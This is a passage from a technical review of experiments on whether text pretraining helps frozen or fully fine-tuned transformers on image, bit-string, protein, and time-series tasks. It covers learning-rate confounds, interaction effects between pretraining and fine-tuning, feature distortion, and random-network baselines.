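| Random-frozen | 38.9 ± 0.3 | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 61.8 ± 0.2 | 44.2 ± 0.3 |
| Pretrained-frozen | 46.1 ± 0.3 | 98.5 ± 0.1 | 66.3 ± 0.0 | 54.7 ± 1.4 |
| Random-tuned | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 98.7 ± 0.0 | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 62.0 ± 0.7 |
| Pretrained-tuned | 56.3 ± 0.9 | 99.0 ± 0.0 | 77.7 ± 0.1 | 67.8 ± 0.3 |

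(The text of the paper puts the lead of full fine-tuning on single pixels at 4.8 points. Both of the paper's tables that include these scores give 67.8 and 62.0, so the lead is 5.8.)

Frozen networks performed worse than fully trained ones on every task, by a small margin on MNIST and by large margins elsewhere, so the claim that a frozen language model matches full training did not hold. Pretrained frozen weights did outperform random frozen weights on all four tasks. Whether pretraining still helps when the whole network is trained depends on the task, and a later section covers those differences.

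Comparing the two studies' scores shows the reversal most clearly. Every score below comes from a pretrained 12-layer GPT-2, so the differences come from what the researchers trained and how they trained it. The comparison omits ListOps because the repair changed the task.

| Task | Frozen, rate 0.001 | All trained, rate 0.001 | Frozen, best rate | All trained, best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0% | 93.1% (diverged) | 98.5% | 99.0% |
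| CIFAR-10 | 68.2% | 32.9% | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10, single pixels | 38.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% | 67.8% |

Freezing wins on all three tasks at the original learning rate but loses on all three when each condition is trained at its best rate. On the single-pixel task, Rothermel and colleagues found that the fully trained networks would have come out ahead at any lower rate in their sweep. On ListOps, the ranking of the four conditions was different at every rate they tried between 0.00001 and 0.001, so a researcher's conclusion would have depended on which rate they had fixed in advance.

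The learning rate also distorted the comparison between pretrained and random frozen networks, even though both had the same trainable parts. On MNIST, the original study found a pretraining gain of 6.3 points. Tuning the learning rate reduced it to 0.5, because the random network rose from 91.7% to 98.0%. That is slightly above the result for the statistics-only weights at the fixed rate, so part of the apparent effect of weight scale probably came from a learning rate that didn't suit the default scale. On single pixels, tuning instead raised the gain from 2.5 points to 10.5. Lu and colleagues were right that pretraining helps, but their estimates of how much aren't reliable.

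Tuning also removed the original reason for using small networks when training from scratch. A 12-layer GPT-2 trained from scratch reached 77.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.3% for the three-layer network. Training all the weights also took fewer gradient steps. On single pixels, the fully fine-tuned GPT-2 needed 53,000 steps to match the frozen network's best score, which the frozen network took 240,000 steps to reach.

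Rothermel and colleagues think the frozen networks do badly because they underfit, meaning they can't fit even the training data well. On single pixels, the frozen pretrained network got 55.6% of its training pictures right, while the fully fine-tuned one got 91.0%. ListOps supports this explanation less clearly, because the frozen pretrained network had the largest gap between training and test scores of the four networks on that task.

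### Six frozen layers of Gemma

GPT-2 is small by current standards, and frozen layers from a much stronger model might do better. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Abay Bektursun tested this with Gemma 4 31B, which has about 250 times as many weights as GPT-2. Bektursun froze six of its 60 layers, about 2.93 billion weights, and trained a thin interface around them to convert bit strings or robot measurements into Gemma's format and back. Most of the tasks involve copying, matching or transforming bit strings, and the score is the share of bits the network gets wrong, so guessing gives 0.5.

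The study has three controls. The first compares the frozen layers with a small transformer trained from scratch, and the second compares them with the six random frozen layers from the first section. The third repeats the second comparison on a simulated robot arm that has to move two cubes.

Bektursun compared frozen Gemma with a random GPT-2-style network of the same width, because a random copy of Gemma is unusually bad and beating it would prove little. Most transformers shrink their attention scores by a fixed factor before turning them into attention weights, but Gemma doesn't. With random parameters, its scores are so large that each token attends almost entirely to one other token. The GPT-2-style network has the usual scaling. Its error on strings of length 30 was about 0.30 for copying and 0.38 for binary addition, against 0.18 and 0.21 for frozen Gemma.

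On the robot task, a single frozen layer of Gemma succeeded in 60% of trials and a random one in about 1%. The 60% is an average of only three training runs, two of which peaked at 96% and 88% while the third fell to zero. A specialised method scores 74% on the same task. On a second robot task, the pretrained layer reached 97% and a random Gemma layer 87%, so the large gap on the first task isn't typical.

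The scratch-trained control produced the most quoted number. In associative recall, the network sees a list of bit patterns, then one of them again, and has to produce the pattern that followed it. Frozen Gemma's error was 0.05, and the scratch transformer's was 0.44, close to guessing. The appendix has the results on other tasks:

| Task and length | Frozen Gemma, error | Scratch transformer, error |
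|---|---|---|
| Associative recall, 30 | 0.051 | 0.432 |
| Rule 90, 20 | 0.0001 | 0.022 |
| Rule 90, 30 | 0.257 | 0.164 |
| Copying, 30 | 0.193 | 0.068 |
| Bracket matching, 30 | 0.027 | 0.0011 |

Rule 90 is a simple procedure that computes each row of bits from the row above. At length 30, the network trained from scratch did better than frozen Gemma on three of the four tasks, and its error on bracket matching was 25 times lower. A small LSTM with an external memory also did slightly better than frozen Gemma at addition (0.195 against 0.209, where lower is better). Gemma was worse than older kinds of network at predicting continuous signals. Whatever the frozen layers contribute is fairly specific to looking up and matching patterns.

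Bektursun calls the scratch transformer "matched-capacity", but it matches frozen Gemma only in trained parameters. The scratch network has two layers and 6.4 million weights. Frozen Gemma has up to 6.1 million trainable weights plus 2.93 billion fixed ones, about 460 times the scratch network's total. Bektursun also used only two seeds for each result and tried only two learning rates for the scratch network, 0.0001 and 0.0003. Given the rerun of the GPT-2 experiments, this search is too narrow to show that a scratch transformer can't learn associative recall.

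Another experiment in the same paper suggests that size wasn't the obstacle. Bektursun trained a network of 5.3 million weights on associative recall, and on its own it got stuck at an error of 0.41. When it was also trained to imitate Gemma's internal activity, its error fell to 0.05, with no help from Gemma at test time. That was only one run, but it shows that a small network can hold a solution. The scratch network's failure to find one is a training problem, which a better learning rate or a longer run could well fix.

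Gemma may also have been pretrained on more than text. Bektursun describes its pretraining data as text only, but the paper's own reference for the model is titled "Gemma 4: Frontier multimodal intelligence on device". This uncertainty matters little for bit strings, but it makes the study weaker evidence about language in particular.

### Matching words and matching residues

Bektursun also examined which of Gemma's attention heads matter for the bit tasks. Attention heads are parallel units within a self-attention layer that each select which tokens to draw on, and they are unrelated to the output head. Bektursun scored the 192 attention heads in the frozen slice on how strongly they link a word in an English sentence to other occurrences of that word. In a separate experiment, the heads were switched off one at a time on the bit tasks. Four of the five heads that mattered most in that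 experiment were also among the 38 with the highest word-linking scores. The probability of such an overlap by chance is about 1 in 75, according to a permutation test that allows for trying several definitions of "highest".

Switching off one of the four named heads in the robot task cut success from 63% to 10%, while switching off a comparison head cut it to 47%. Over five training runs, the difference was smaller but in the same direction. Within that layer, however, the heads that matched words more strongly tended to matter less, and the network performed at chance on all the bit tasks when only the four named heads were kept. These results are therefore only suggestive evidence for feature reuse.

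*RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, November 2026) found something similar using a different method. It taught the language model Qwen3-8B to predict how proteins fold. The model's original weights stayed frozen, but the training added adapters, small matrices that add a correction to each frozen weight matrix. The adapters have about 700 million parameters, so "frozen" means much less here than it did for GPT-2. The model also gets its input from a separate network already trained on proteins.

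After this training, in all eight versions of the model examined, the same ten attention heads tracked which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein. In the original Qwen, seven of those ten heads link a word to an earlier copy of itself, when fewer than one would be expected to do so by chance. The heads didn't track contacts between amino acids until the adapters had changed them. Pretraining seems to have supplied a mechanism for finding matching items, and training on proteins then changed what counts as a match.

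Lu, Bau and Jin also tested whether text pretraining helps with protein folding, using about 2,000 proteins and two seeds. With the base frozen, pretrained Qwen scored 0.075 higher on lDDT than a copy whose weights they had shuffled within each matrix. lDDT measures, from 0 to 1, how well the predicted distances between nearby atoms match the real ones. Shuffling preserves every weight's value and destroys only the arrangement, so it is a stricter version of the statistics-only control. Pretrained Qwen also scored 0.054 higher than a transformer trained from scratch, though that transformer had only as many weights as Qwen's adapters.

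When all the weights were trained, pretrained Qwen's advantage didn't last. It was 8 to 9 points ahead of the randomly initialised network (on a 100-point scale) after 4,000 updates, level by 16,000, and behind at the end in both runs. The GPT-2 rerun didn't cover proteins, so these small experiments are the best available check on the original protein result. They agree with the rerun's results on other tasks that text pretraining helps a frozen network but can be unnecessary when all the weights are trained.

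### Images and time series since 2025

Recent studies of images have mostly trained the whole network. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (Luo and Shen, 2026) compared language-pretrained and random starting weights for image classification. On CIFAR-10, language pretraining raised GPT-2's accuracy by 1.1 points and that of the larger Llama 3.2 1B by 9.7. But the randomly initialised Llama scored 79.7%, well below the randomly initialised GPT-2 at 86.0%, which suggests that its training went badly. Luo and Shen used a learning rate of 0.001 for all these runs and varied it only in a different experiment, so Llama's larger gain may have the same cause as the 2021 results.

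They also trained only the first few layers of pretrained GPT-2 and froze the rest. Training five layers gave 85.5% on CIFAR-10, close to the 87.1% from training everything. The later layers evidently don't need to change much, but no run froze them at random weights, so we can't tell whether their pretraining helped. *Better Together* (2025) found that starting an image classifier from BERT's weights beat starting from random ones on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, both with the body frozen and with it trained.

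Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining*, found that training a model on text alone first did not improve the pictures it generated from captions, even though its input was text. The model learned from about 100 million captioned images, and those captions may have been enough for it to learn what it needed about language.

Forecasting is the other area where frozen language models have become common, with past measurements as the input instead of a sentence. A randomly initialised copy of the language model can be too weak a baseline here. In one of the set-ups in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (2026), pretrained weights beat random ones in all 17 tests, but removing the language model entirely also beat random weights in all 17 and beat pretrained weights in five. In a similar test in *Discrete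 Prototypical Memories for Federated Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), replacing a frozen GPT-2 with two small trainable layers gave lower error in 20 of 28 cases, with about a tenth of the parameters.

*From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability* (2025) found that a transformer trained from scratch needed about 50 million time-series samples to forecast as well as one built around a frozen GPT-2. When the researchers trained the whole network, starting from the language model's weights gave no significant advantage over starting from random ones.

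## Why the two contributions do not add up

On the single-pixel task of Rothermel and colleagues, pretraining added 10.5 points when the body was frozen and 5.8 when it was trained. Training the body also has two gains, one starting from pretrained weights and one from random weights. Averaging can reduce each pair of gains to one number, but the choice of average is a convention.

### Four gains and an interaction

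Write RF, PF, RT and PT for the scores of the random-frozen, pretrained-frozen, random-tuned and pretrained-tuned networks. Then:

- pretraining gain with the body frozen = PF − RF
- pretraining gain with the body trained = PT − RT
- gain from training a random body = RT − RF
- gain from training a pretrained body = PT − PF
- interaction = (PT − RT) − (PF − RF)

Subtracting the two training gains, (PT − PF) − (RT − RF), gives the same interaction, so it can't be attributed to pretraining or fine-tuning alone. The contributions add up if the interaction is zero, but if it is negative, the gain from combining them is smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

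On single pixels, training the body adds 17.8 points to a random network and 13.1 to a pretrained one. If the two contributions added up, the random-frozen score of 44.2% plus 10.5 points for pretraining and 17.8 for training would give 72.5%. The actual score was 67.8%, so the interaction is −4.7 points.

The next table shows the same calculations for all four tasks, in percentage points. Every figure is derived from the published scores.

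| Task | Pretraining gain, frozen | Pretraining gain, trained | Training gain, random start | Training gain, pretrained start | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 7.2 | −1.3 | 18.7 | 10.2 | −8.5 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.5 | −0.1 | 16.0 | 11.4 | −4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, single pixels | 10.5 | 5.8 | 17.8 | 13.1 | −4.7 |

All four interactions are negative. If the runs were independent, the published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 1.3 points for the ListOps interaction and 1.6 for the single-pixel one. These estimates are rough because each score averages only three runs, but both interactions are probably real. The MNIST interaction is barely larger than the rounding. On ListOps, the loss of 1.3 points with the body trained has a standard error of about 1.2, so it is weak evidence that pretraining did harm.

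The interaction also depends on the network. Rothermel and colleagues ran three of the tasks on DistilGPT2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2. On single pixels, pretraining added 6.1 points when the weights were frozen and 5.8 when they were trained, so the interaction almost vanished. On ordinary CIFAR-10, the interaction was −5.8, slightly larger than with 12 layers.

### Dividing the total between the two stages

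The best single-pixel score is 23.6 points higher than the worst. If pretraining is added first, it adds 10.5 points and body training then adds 13.1. In the opposite order, body training adds 17.8 points and pretraining adds 5.8. Averaged over the two orders, pretraining adds 8.15 points and body training adds 15.45, which sum to 23.6. On ListOps, the same averages are 2.95 points for pretraining and 14.45 for body training.

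Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and they use it to divide a joint payoff among the members of a team. For ingredient i out of n, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the score with the set of ingredients S, and the sum runs over every set that leaves i out. With two ingredients, each order gets a weight of one half, and the Shapley value equals what statisticians call the main effect. *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the formula to a larger set of factors, including the amount of pretraining data, to rank how much each matters to a model's predicted performance.

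Each gain in the table is a causal effect in a plain sense, because it compares networks that differ in one ingredient. The Shapley value adds a rule for sharing out the interaction, which here takes 2.35 points off each side. The four scores don't support an equal split over any other, so the resulting shares are easy to mistake for a discovery about causes. Pretraining always happens first, so someone could reasonably prefer the chronological division of 10.5 and 13.1.

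*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the effect of a training stage as the final model's performance minus the performance of the same run with that stage skipped. Under this rule, pretraining would contribute 5.8 points on single pixels and body training 13.1. Their sum, 18.9, is 4.7 short of the total because the rule counts only the part of each stage's contribution that the other can't replace.

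To save compute, Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect from the original run instead of retraining. Their first-order approximation adds up the estimated effects of the individual training steps. The estimate for skipping two stages together is therefore always the sum of the estimates for skipping each, so it can't reveal an interaction like the ones in the table.

### Scales, ceilings and missing scores

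Measuring gains in points of error instead of accuracy changes only their signs, but measuring the share of errors removed can change whether the two contributions appear to interact. Suppose pretraining halves the errors whether or not the body is trained, and training the body also halves them. Error could then fall from 40% to 20% with either one and to 10% with both. Pretraining adds 20 points of accuracy on its own and 10 when the body is also trained, an interaction of −10 points, even though it halves the errors in both cases.

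The sign of the interaction can also depend on the scale, as DistilGPT2's single-pixel scores show. Pretraining added 6.1 points with the body frozen and 5.8 with it trained, so the interaction is slightly negative in points. But pretraining removed 11.1% of the errors with the body frozen and 14.4% with it trained, so the interaction is positive when measured by the share of errors removed. Both scales are valid, so anyone claiming that pretraining and fine-tuning "overlap" or "reinforce each other" should specify the scale.

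Scores near 100% leave little room for improvement. On MNIST the random network reached 98.7% after full training, so pretraining could have added at most 1.3 points, and it added 0.3. The gain on single pixels was larger, at 5.8 points, but it removed 15% of the remaining errors, compared with about 23% on MNIST. Rounding alone could move the 23% figure by several percentage points. *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a similar case in text classification, with accuracy of about 0.99 both with and without pretraining on a full dataset. This tie doesn't show that the pretrained weights were useless, since a harder test might separate the two networks.

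A missing condition causes a larger error. If nobody had run the random-frozen network on single pixels and its score were assumed to be zero, the Shapley value would give pretraining 30.25 points and body training 37.55, instead of 8.15 and 15.45. Assuming the 10% expected from guessing would still give 25.25 and 32.55. The extra points come from what a random frozen body achieves with its few trainable parts, so they belong to neither pretraining nor body training. Wu and colleagues' BERT study lacks the same condition, and no way of dividing its scores can make up for that.

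### How fine-tuning can damage good features

A negative interaction has at least two possible causes. Task training may teach the network some of what it already learned in pretraining, so the benefits overlap, or task training may damage part of what pretraining provided. Training the body raised the pretrained network's score on all four GPT-2 tasks, so any damage there was smaller than the benefit. The damage can be larger on test data that differ from the training data.

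Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, traced the problem to the new head. The head starts with random weights, so its first predictions are poor even if the features, the body's outputs, are excellent. Full fine-tuning reduces the errors by changing the head and body together. The features of inputs that resemble the fine-tuning examples shift to suit a half-trained head, while the features of other inputs shift less. The finished head fits the shifted features, so its predictions are worse on the other inputs.

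This can happen even in a network with two inputs. Let its output be v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where v is the head and b₁ and b₂ are the body. Suppose the correct rule is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has set both b₁ and b₂ to 1, which is ideal, so the network only has to learn that v should be 2. Suppose also that x₂ is zero in every training example.

A linear probe keeps the body fixed and finds v = 2, which is correct for all inputs. Fine-tuning from v = 0 raises v and b₁ together until their product is 2, and under Kumar and colleagues' equations it stops at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The network now fits the training examples perfectly, but b₂ is still 1 because no example involved x₂, so the network multiplies x₂ by 1.25 instead of 2.

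Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for networks with two linear layers whose training examples don't cover every direction of the input space. If the pretrained features are good enough, the error on shifted data stays above a fixed bound throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem. The probe loses its advantage on data like the training set, where fine-tuning does better whenever the pretrained features are imperfect, because it can correct them.

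Their remedy was to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune everything, starting from the probe's head. In the example above, the head would already be 2, the training error would be zero and the body would have no reason to move. They tested all three methods on image networks, with these average accuracies:

| Method | Test pictures like the training ones (6 datasets) | Shifted test pictures (10 datasets) |
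|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probe, then fine-tune | 85.7% | 68.9% |

In one shift, the network learned to recognise bears from images of black bears and sloth bears, then was tested on brown bears and polar bears. In another, it trained on satellite images of North America and was tested on images of Africa and Europe. The comparison was fairer than many in this field because Kumar and colleagues tried several learning rates for fine-tuning and chose one using validation data. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point, the probe still scored higher than fine-tuning, 67.1% to 61.3%.

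Most of the probe's average lead comes from three of the ten shifts, where the gaps were 18 to 24 points. As the theory predicts, full fine-tuning did better on the two test sets built to resemble the training data closely. It also did better on shifted pictures of animals, by 71% to 66%, when the pretrained network was an older one with worse features, which the theory predicts too.

Measurements of the features support some of the theory's predictions more strongly than others. On the animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary test pictures by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted ones by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the shifted pictures' features move less, but the difference is only about 11%, whereas in the linear theory features don't move at all in directions the fine-tuning data doesn't cover. Probing first had a much clearer effect, cutting both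 distances by a factor of nearly 20.

Kumar and colleagues mention that both methods beat training from scratch, but their main results don't include scores for randomly initialised networks, so readers cannot calculate the pretraining gain or the interaction on shifted data.

### What later work found about distortion

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) uses a linear approximation to the network to derive a formula for how far the features move. The movement depends on the head's starting weights multiplied by the errors on the training examples. A good starting head makes those errors smaller before the body begins to change, which helps explain why the body's features then move less.

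Probing first is now a common way to preserve performance on shifted data. *Proxy-FDA* (2025) lists it alongside combining the original model with the fine-tuned one, and fine-tuning with the pretraining objective. In *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), where separate users adapt a shared model to their own data, probing first consistently beat full fine-tuning. Larger feature distortion also went with larger drops in performance across all users' data.

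However, a loss from fine-tuning does not always indicate a bad head. In *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice*, Kokate, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared frozen and fully fine-tuned networks for reading brain activity. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by more than a point in 28 of 109 comparisons, but the losses depended heavily on the network. It made EEGPT worse in 19 of 24 comparisons, in one case lowering accuracy from 53.6% to 34.0% on a task where guessing scores 25%. It improved CBraMod in 19 of 25.

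Kokate and colleagues attribute the losses to feature distortion. But they fine-tuned all the networks at a single learning rate, and they measured accuracy, not how far the features had moved. A learning rate that is too high for EEGPT would produce the same pattern, as it did for Lu and colleagues' fully trained GPT-2.

Probing first may also give less protection than the 2022 theory suggests. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a task that needs one feature missing from the pretrained network. A probe trained without that feature gives the old features the wrong weights, because they must compensate for the missing one. Once fine-tuning starts to learn the new feature, those weights must change again, and the old features change with them. In their simulation, probing first delayed the distortion,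 but the final amount was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

Training the output layer much faster than the hidden layer worked. The old features then stayed almost fixed while the network learned the new one. Penalising the hidden weights for moving away from their pretrained values also worked. On real pictures of animals, however, Kumar and colleagues found that probing first beat both a faster-learning output layer and a penalty of this kind. The simulation may exaggerate the problem, since its network has only two layers and exactly one new feature to learn.

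Boursier and Flammarion also show that pretraining can supply features the network could not have learned from the task data alone. Their simulation has 20 old features and one new one, each made of 500 numbers, and 4,000 training examples. A network trained from scratch must determine about 10,500 numbers, too many for so few examples. A pretrained network has only the new feature's 500 hidden-layer numbers left to find. Under their assumptions, the number of examples it needs grows with the number of inputs but not with the number of old features. A network with a frozen body can't learn the new feature, so this task needs both pretraining and fine-tuning.

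### Reusing features or learning new ones

Fine-tuning and training from scratch reduce the same error on the same examples. In a large network, many sets of weights fit those examples perfectly, and the starting weights influence which set training reaches. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives that influence exactly for a network simple enough to solve.

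Their diagonal linear network multiplies each input by its own coefficient and adds up the results. Each coefficient is the difference between two products, each of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight, so it can start at zero and become either positive or negative. A feature in this model is an input with a nonzero coefficient. In most of their examples, a tenth of the inputs matter for the pretraining task, and the fine-tuning task may use the same inputs, some of them, or entirely different ones.

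After pretraining, Anguita and colleagues keep the sizes of the first-layer weights but reset the second layer, so that every coefficient is zero again. The network no longer has its old answers. It has only larger first-layer weights on the inputs that were useful before, which make those inputs easier to use again. Three settings control how strong this head start is:

- c is the overall size of the weights before pretraining.
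- λ, between −1 and 1, compares the two layers before pretraining. A positive value means that the first layer's weights are larger.
- γ is the size of the second-layer weights after the reset.

Anguita and colleagues proved that fine-tuning, if it runs until the error on the training examples is zero, picks the solution with the lowest total cost. Each coefficient has a cost that rises with its size and falls with a quantity k, where

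√k = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)) + γ²

and β is the coefficient the same input had after pretraining. A large β makes k large and the input cheap to reuse. Take c = 0.001 with λ and γ at zero, the starting point for most of their error curves. By this formula, a coefficient of typical size costs about 15 times as much on an input that pretraining ignored as on one that it used. With c = 10 the two costs differ by only about 2%, and pretraining hardly matters. The pretraining task and the solution learned in pretraining are the same in both cases, so how well a network did in pretraining doesn't determine how much it will gain from it later.

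The costs create two separate preferences, one for inputs that pretraining used and one for solutions that use few inputs. Researchers call training "rich" when it learns features suited to the task and "lazy" when the features stay nearly fixed. In this model, rich training prefers few inputs, and lazy training has no such preference. Anguita and colleagues describe four regimes:

| What fine-tuning favours | Settings that produce it | Task on which it did best |
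|---|---|---|
| Few inputs, old or new (rich) | λ near −1, small γ | No inputs in common with pretraining |
| Old inputs, with little selection among them (lazy) | Small c, λ near 1 | Exactly the same inputs |
| Neither old inputs nor few inputs (lazy) | Large c or large γ | None of the three tested |
| Few inputs, preferably old ones (rich) | Small c and γ, intermediate λ | A small subset of the old inputs |

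No setting lets a network rely heavily on its pretrained features and also quickly discard the ones the new task doesn't need. A network that discards features easily gets less from pretraining.

To predict the error on new data, Anguita and colleagues borrowed the replica method from statistical physics. The error is the squared distance between the learned coefficients and the true ones. The method replaces learning thousands of coefficients at once with estimating a typical one from a noisy measurement. The noise comes from mistakes in all the other coefficients, so it shrinks as the average error falls or as the number of examples per input rises. The predicted error is the value consistent with the noise it produces. The method isn't rigorous in general, but its predicted curves matched simulations of the network.

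The curves show that the best value of λ depends on the tasks. Lowering λ increased the error when fine-tuning used all the old inputs, but reduced it when fine-tuning used only a tenth of them. Even with complete overlap, lowering λ could help if pretraining had too little data to find the right coefficients, because the network then had mistakes to correct.

Anguita and colleagues then tried the same three adjustments on ResNet-18, an image network. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and larger weights throughout the network reduced it. Shrinking the final layer before fine-tuning helped at intermediate amounts of data. During fine-tuning, the last layer's activity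 became simpler but stayed mostly within the dimensions it had used before. The theory predicts this for a network that reuses features and refines them.

Smaller starting weights in the early layers still helped with a different optimiser, with a 60/40 division of the classes, and when the fine-tuning task was recognising house numbers. In a small transformer, smaller starting weights in the input layer also generally lowered the error. That network learned addition and multiplication with remainders, as on a clock face, for three clock sizes and then moved to nine, including the original three. Clock sizes that shared no prime factors with the original three were noticeably harder, which fits the idea that the network was reusing features.

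These tests support the claim that the scale of the weights matters, but they only partly test the explanation. They did not control how many features the image tasks shared, so they leave largely untested, outside the simple model, the central prediction that the best setting depends on this overlap. The ranking of individual scale values was also inconsistent, though the differences were not significant. ResNets contain normalisation layers that cancel much of the effect of weight size on the network's output. In these networks, smaller weights also change more relative to their size with each gradient step, so part of the improvement could come from a higher effective learning rate.

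## What a frozen random network already achieves

On the single-pixel task, a frozen GPT-2 with random weights classified 44.2% of the pictures correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. A score like this is the baseline for every pretraining gain measured with a frozen body. It can be well above chance because random layers often make an input easier to classify, and because training even a few parameters can improve accuracy considerably.

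### Separating classes with random features

XOR is the standard small example. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A linear classifier can't solve this. It would have to score both (0,1) and (1,0) above some threshold and both (0,0) and (1,1) below it, but any weighted sum gives the two pairs the same total.

Now put three features with arbitrary weights in front of the classifier. Each is a weighted sum with negative results set to zero:

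- h₁ = max(0, 0.9x₁ + 0.7x₂ − 0.8)
- h₂ = max(0, −0.5x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.1)
- h₃ = max(0, 0.6x₁ − 0.4x₂ + 0.2)

| x₁, x₂ | XOR | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₂ + h₃ − h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

A threshold of 0.5 on the last column gets all four cases right. Training only has to find the three output weights and the threshold, while the features stay fixed. Some random draws fail, because a feature that is zero for all four inputs adds nothing, and one that is positive for all four is just a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂. Dozens of random features are very likely to include a usable set.

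With more features than training examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even meaningless ones. Its accuracy on new examples, though, depends on the random layers giving similar inputs similar outputs, so that what it learned about one example carries over to similar ones. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves the related result that a suitable prompt can make a transformer with entirely random weights reproduce a kernel estimator. This classical method averages the answers to known examples, giving the most weight to those most similar to the new input.

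### Training a few parameters inside a random network

*Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) points out that the idea of learning a weighted sum of random features goes back to the perceptron of the early 1960s. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos trained parameters inside the network instead of at the end. They froze image networks at their random starting weights and trained only the batch-norm parameters. Batch norm works much like the layer norm in GPT-2, with a learned scale and shift for each channel (the output of one feature detector).

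A 110-layer network trained this way classified 69.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, although only 8,300 of its 1.7 million parameters could change and even its output layer stayed random. Full training reached 93.3%. Accuracy rose with depth, from 48% with 14 layers to 82% with 866. Deeper networks have more random features to use, but they also have more scales and shifts to train. The 866-layer network has about 65,000 scales and shifts, which is less than 1% of its own parameters but more than a third of the 14-layer network's total parameter count.

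The position of those parameters matters as well as their number. When Frankle and colleagues instead trained the same number of randomly chosen weights in each channel, accuracy reached only 56%. A scale can switch off a whole feature, and the networks with trained scales switched off between a quarter and a half of their channels.

Rosenfeld and Tsotsos had earlier reached only 61% and 30% with two networks of this kind after ten passes through the data. Frankle and colleagues trained similar numbers of parameters for much longer and reached about 80% and 70%. Researchers who stop training a random baseline early will therefore overstate the gain from pretraining.

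Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the random attention and feedforward layers of two-layer transformers and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. The tasks were modular addition, looking up a value by its marker in a long list, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether brackets balance.

| Task | Random body, width 1,024 | Random body, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
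|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainders | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Looking up a value | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Balanced brackets | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

The wide random networks solved every task, and the narrow ones did much worse. Zhong and Andreas explain this as subspace selection. A wide random network computes many things in different directions of its internal space, and training the embeddings steers the input into a few directions where the computation happens to suit the task. In support, they found that a random network could imitate a small target network well only if the target computed in few dimensions. The error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 32.

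Training only the output layer worked much less well. On modular addition, it scored 47.9% on the training examples but only 0.4% on new ones.

Training only the embeddings has limits. On a task that required memorising arbitrary number triples, a fully trained transformer learned 80.5% of them and a random one learned 4.5%. The random network could adjust 40% of its parameters, so the shortage of trainable parameters explains only part of the gap. It stored 0.41 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 2.88 for the fully trained network. On simple children's stories, a random transformer with about 10 million trainable parameters predicted text only about as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. The stories the random transformer wrote were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

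### Seven time-series models and their random copies

These experiments show what random networks can do on chosen tasks, but not how much of a published model's score a random copy would match. In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) measured this for seven models pretrained on time series, such as sensor readings and medical recordings. For each model, they made five copies with different random weights, froze those weights, and trained four kinds of classifier on the outputs, two linear and two that could draw curved boundaries between classes.

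They used a public archive of 30 classification datasets. Each model had complete results on 26 or 27 of them, for a total of 183 comparisons. They also chose the classifier settings separately for every random copy, using only training data, which avoids the unequal tuning that spoiled several comparisons in earlier sections.

| Model | Pretrained | Random | Mean gain in points (95% interval) | Median gain | Datasets where pretraining helped | Corrected p-value |
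|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT-Small | 70.3% | 68.0% | 2.29 (−1.20 to 5.46) | 2.40 | 21 of 26 | 0.066 |
| MOMENT-Base | 69.8% | 68.4% | 1.43 (−2.02 to 4.67) | 1.20 | 17 of 26 | 0.233 |
| MOMENT-Large | 70.2% | 68.4% | 1.76 (−1.73 to 4.82) | 2.35 | 16 of 26 | 0.225 |
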